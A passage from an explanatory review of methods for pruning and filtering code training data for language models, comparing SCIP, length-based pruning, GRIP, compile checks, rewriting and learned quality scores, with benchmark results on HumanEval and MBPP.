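All the runs used the same model size, source dataset and pruned fraction. Testing at one size is a reasonable way to choose a dataset. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. They found that ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better with the same amount of compute. Those results were for multiple-choice questions. On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' pass@1 scores were almost useless for ranking the datasets, because the problems were too hard for them.

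Even an accurate ranking doesn't show how a gain changes as models and datasets grow. SCIP's advantage could widen with more data, stay the same or disappear. To find out, Yang and colleagues would have needed to vary the amount of source data and compare SCIP with random pruning at each size. Testing for a change in the scaling exponent would also require several pruned fractions. Three dataset sizes and three fractions, each with a random control, would take 18 runs. The published table and the search for α took about 13 runs.

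## Later training experiments: file length, syntax checks and quality scores

The year after SCIP, five of its authors tested it again with a larger model, training three models for every condition. They also compared it with deleting the longest files, which requires no embeddings. They tried this partly because they had found a problem in the embeddings that SCIP relies on.

### Short files crowd together

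Singh and colleagues repeated the first two steps of SCIP and plotted each file's length against its distance from the nearest centroid. The plot showed that StarEncoder had placed most of the short files in one small, dense region, which is why 37 of the 100 centroids nearly coincide. Longer files were more spread out.

The team read some of the short files to see what they had in common besides length. Hundreds of thousands of them, about 3% of the dataset, were files that the web framework Django generates automatically when a database changes. The team found no other shared feature.

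A file far from its centroid might be broken or just long. Length could therefore also explain which real files SCIP deletes and why deleting them might help. It can't explain why planted errors moved files, because removing a bracket hardly changes a file's length.

### How much text each method removed

Every pruning method in the 2023 comparison deleted 20% of the files, but Singh and colleagues counted the tokens and found that the methods removed very different amounts of text. The last column of the table below uses the dataset's average of about 1,620 tokens per file.

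| Method | Share of tokens removed | Average length of a removed file |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-prototypes | 4.1% | 330 tokens |
| SemDeDup | 5.7% | 460 tokens |
| D4 | 5.8% | 470 tokens |
| Random | 20.0% | 1,620 tokens |
| Far from centroids only | 20.2% | 1,640 tokens |
| SCIP, combined | 24.6% | 1,990 tokens |
| Small clusters only | 25.1% | 2,030 tokens |

The three older methods removed mostly short files, probably because short files crowd together in StarEncoder's embedding space. SSL-prototypes deletes the files nearest a centroid, and SemDeDup deletes files very close to another file. Short files tend to meet both conditions whatever they contain. Singh and colleagues deliberately pruned the shortest files in some smaller experiments, but this was not effective. The older methods may therefore have done badly in 2023 because of the embedding model, and not because removing duplicates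 and typical examples is a bad idea for code.

The table gives less support for the idea that SCIP works by removing long files. Singh and colleagues write that pruning points far from centroids often correlates with pruning long files, but the distance rule alone removed hardly more tokens than random pruning. The files removed by deleting small clusters were, on average, only about a third longer than those kept.

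Deleting the longest 20% of files would remove over half the text, whereas SCIP removed a quarter of it. The longest 2% of files hold 20% of the tokens, and files of more than about 3,600 tokens hold half. Files above that length can make up at most 16% of all files, because a larger share would hold more than half the tokens, so the longest 20% would include all of them.

The average could still hide a pattern in file length. A few very long files pull it up, so most files are shorter than 1,620 tokens. A rule could delete many moderately long files, keep the shortest and the very longest, and end up with the same token count as random pruning. To test whether length matters, researchers could train a second model after deleting random files matched one for one in length to those SCIP deletes. If it did as well as the SCIP model, length would be enough to explain the gain. Singh and colleagues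 did not include this control.

### What is in the longest files

The longest Python file in the dataset is a single list of names and phone numbers. The fourth longest is a hangman game that repeats essentially the same if-statement thousands of times, apparently because its author didn't know about loops. The fifth is a table that matches symbols to their character codes. Each of the five longest files has about 500,000 tokens, about 300 times the average.

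The hangman game may work perfectly well, and none of this code is broken in the way that SCIP's corruptions imitate. The game is poor training data because a model learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy of an if-statement, yet processing that copy takes as much computation as processing the first. This is close to the redundancy that Morcos's earlier methods were designed to find, but here the repetition is within a single file, so comparing whole files can't detect it.

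### The 2024 training runs

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is more than four times the size of the 2023 model. They drew three random halves of the dataset, pruned each half separately, and trained a model on each half under five conditions: no pruning, SCIP with its best 2023 settings, and deleting the longest files until 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens were gone. The 15 runs took about 25,000 GPU-hours. Each run lasted 16,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, which meant two passes over an unpruned half and four over the most heavily pruned one.

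The outcome depended on when they measured it:

- **After one pass over each dataset,** the model with 50% of its tokens removed matched the unpruned model, so it needed half the training.
- **After 8,000 steps,** when every model had trained on the same number of tokens, it was 3.5 points ahead of no pruning on HumanEval and 1.5 points ahead on MBPP. SCIP did poorly.
- **After 16,000 steps,** the lead from length pruning had not lasted. SCIP had overtaken no pruning on HumanEval and drawn level on MBPP, and length pruning did no better than SCIP.

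The last result supports SCIP more than the paper's emphasis on length suggests. With a different model and repeated runs, SCIP beat no pruning on HumanEval and gained nothing on MBPP, the same pattern as in 2023. The 2023 runs were about three times as long, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SCIP may do better with more training. However, its weak start counts against the earlier claim that SCIP speeds up training.

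The error bars improve on 2023, but they leave out some of the uncertainty. They show how much scores varied across three random halves, any two of which share about half their files. All the models also answered the same 164 HumanEval problems, so averaging three runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems. The largest gain that the paper highlights, 3.5 points, is only about six problems and comes from a checkpoint halfway through training.

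The lead probably disappeared because the model saw the same files repeatedly. Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out files. With the most heavily pruned data, perplexity began to rise at around 10,000 steps, after about two and a half passes, a sign that the model was memorizing its training files. Heavy pruning suits a short run because the model trains on better data, but in a long run it has to repeat that data. Singh and colleagues cite the earlier theory of pruning and point out that a larger source dataset would postpone the problem.

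### The cost of training on short files

HumanEval and MBPP problems have short solutions, so a model trained only on short files has an advantage on them. The longest file left after the heaviest pruning had about 3,600 tokens. When Singh and colleagues grouped the held-out files by length, the model trained on this pruned data was generally worse at predicting the long ones. Some of the benchmark gain may therefore come from specializing in short code.

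They suggest that this may not matter for a model limited to 4,096 tokens at a time, as theirs was. It would matter a great deal for a model that has to work across a large program. The same doubt applies to SCIP's gain, since the 2023 paper used the same two benchmarks and SCIP also removes files that are longer than average.

The perplexity results do support the view that the very longest files are of low quality. Files over the 4,096-token limit were harder for the unpruned model to predict, because training had cut them into pieces, but the longest files were easier again. Losing the surrounding context apparently did little harm there, as would be expected if each piece looked much like the last. Singh and colleagues do not extend the finding to ordinary prose, because they suspect that long prose documents are generally not of low quality. They also tested only fine-tuning, and leave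 open whether long, repetitive files are useful earlier in training.

### Another embedding model crowds the long files

Length also shaped the embeddings in Kitanidis and Hunter's tests, but its effect can run in the opposite direction. In *GRIP*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose training code using an embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The longer a file was, the closer its ten nearest neighbours were in the embedding space, so long files looked like near-duplicates of one another even when they weren't.

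This is a problem for any method that prefers files in sparse regions. GRIP corrects for it by making a file's chance of selection proportional to

(1/ρ(x)) × (ℓ(x)/ℓ_avg)^β,

where ρ(x) is the density of files around file x, ℓ(x) is its length and ℓ_avg is the average length. The first factor favours isolated files and the second favours long ones. With β = 0.3, the value in the experiments, a file of ten times the average length gets about twice the weight it would otherwise have.

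Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, adding one part of the method at a time. Favouring isolated files without correcting for length made little difference. HumanEval rose from 44.8% to 45.4%, and MBPP fell from 30.8% to 30.5%. With the correction, HumanEval reached 47.2% and MBPP 32.5%. The scores have no error bars, and the correction's 1.8-point gain on HumanEval amounts to three problems. Wang and colleagues also didn't test favouring long files without considering density, so the correction may have helped just by adding long files.

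That would seem to contradict Singh and colleagues, who got better results by deleting long files. But GRIP also gives more weight to clusters whose files a language model rates highly, which may already keep out many of the phone lists and symbol tables. Wang and colleagues compared GRIP with random selection and with partial versions of itself, but not with SCIP. On these embeddings, SCIP's distance rule would probably keep long files, because they sit in dense regions, and could delete quite different code for reasons unrelated to errors.

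### Testing whether the code compiles

A much simpler way to find files with syntax errors is to try to compile them. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes SwallowCode, a dataset built using this check as the first step. The check removed the 9.7% of Python files that failed to compile under Python 3.10. Some of these may have been working programs in Python 2, an older version of the language with slightly different syntax.

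The SwallowCode team then applied stricter filters and finally had a language model rewrite the remaining files. At each stage they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but tests the solutions more thoroughly. These are the final scores.

| Code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
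| Unfiltered | 36.89% | 31.40% |
| Only files that compile | 37.87% | 31.10% |
| Also passing a style checker | 39.45% | 33.17% |
| Rewritten for style | 48.60% | 41.10% |
| Rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | 53.96% | 48.05% |

The gain from the compile check was small. On HumanEval, the filtered model was ahead by 0.6 to 3.0 points at all five checkpoints, but on HumanEval+ it was slightly behind at the last two. So even a filter that finds every syntax error may improve a model only a little. SCIP's 3-point gain is therefore less likely to have come from removing such errors, which it can find only indirectly.

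Rewriting had a far larger effect. Besides changing the number of errors, the rewriting model, which had 70 billion parameters, could add good code that the original files never contained. The first round of rewriting took about 23,700 GPU-hours, 15 times as many as one training run, though other developers can reuse the result.

Rewriting for style also lowered MBPP scores by about 10 points because it changed how the model named functions. MBPP has functions with names like `is_Power_Of_Two`, and a model trained on the rewritten code tended to write such names in lower case, as Python's style guide recommends. The tests then failed because no function had the expected name. The team dropped MBPP from their evaluation.

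### Learned quality scores

A compile check misses the hangman game and the phone list because both run without errors. Several teams have instead asked a large language model to grade a sample of files, then trained a smaller model to predict the grades.

Stack-Edu, a filtered code collection, does this with StarEncoder, the same model that SCIP uses. Llama 3 graded 500,000 pieces of code from 0 to 5, and the developers used the grades to train a classifier for each programming language. SCIP has no such grades, so it infers quality from the positions of files. Stack-Edu's developers reported higher HumanEval scores than with unfiltered code, but in the SwallowCode team's test, a model trained on Stack-Edu's Python files scored 36.95%, almost the same as one trained on the unfiltered files in the table above.

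In *Seed-Coder*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance first discarded files with syntax errors. They then had a language model grade about 222,000 files for qualities such as readability and modularity, trained a smaller model on the grades, and dropped the lowest-scoring files, roughly 10% of the total. They told the language model to give zero to files consisting mostly of data and to automatically generated code, with Django's as the example. Singh and colleagues had found both kinds, but pruning by length removes the long data files and leaves the short Django ones. However, the smaller model was less reliable on these zero-score files than on others.

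Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, compared filtering by Seed-Coder's grading criteria with filtering by fixed rules. After 500 billion tokens of training, the model trained with Seed-Coder's criteria scored 3.4 points higher on MBPP, 0.27 points higher on HumanEval (less than half a problem) and 0.19 points lower on a stricter version of HumanEval. They call the gains modest. Like the SwallowCode team, they got more from rewriting data than from filtering it, in their case with mathematical text.

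High grades may not identify the files that help a model most. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 20,000 files. For each one, they trained a model with about 1 billion parameters for one step on that file alone, then measured how much better it predicted correct solutions to benchmark problems. Neither GPT-4o's grades for educational value nor perplexity could separate the helpful files from the unhelpful ones.

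Which files helped also depended on the test. Xing and colleagues found no notable correlation between a file's effect on the Python version of HumanEval and its effect on MBPP, although both consist of short Python problems. This makes it more plausible that the two halves of SCIP really moved scores on those benchmarks in different directions in 2023.
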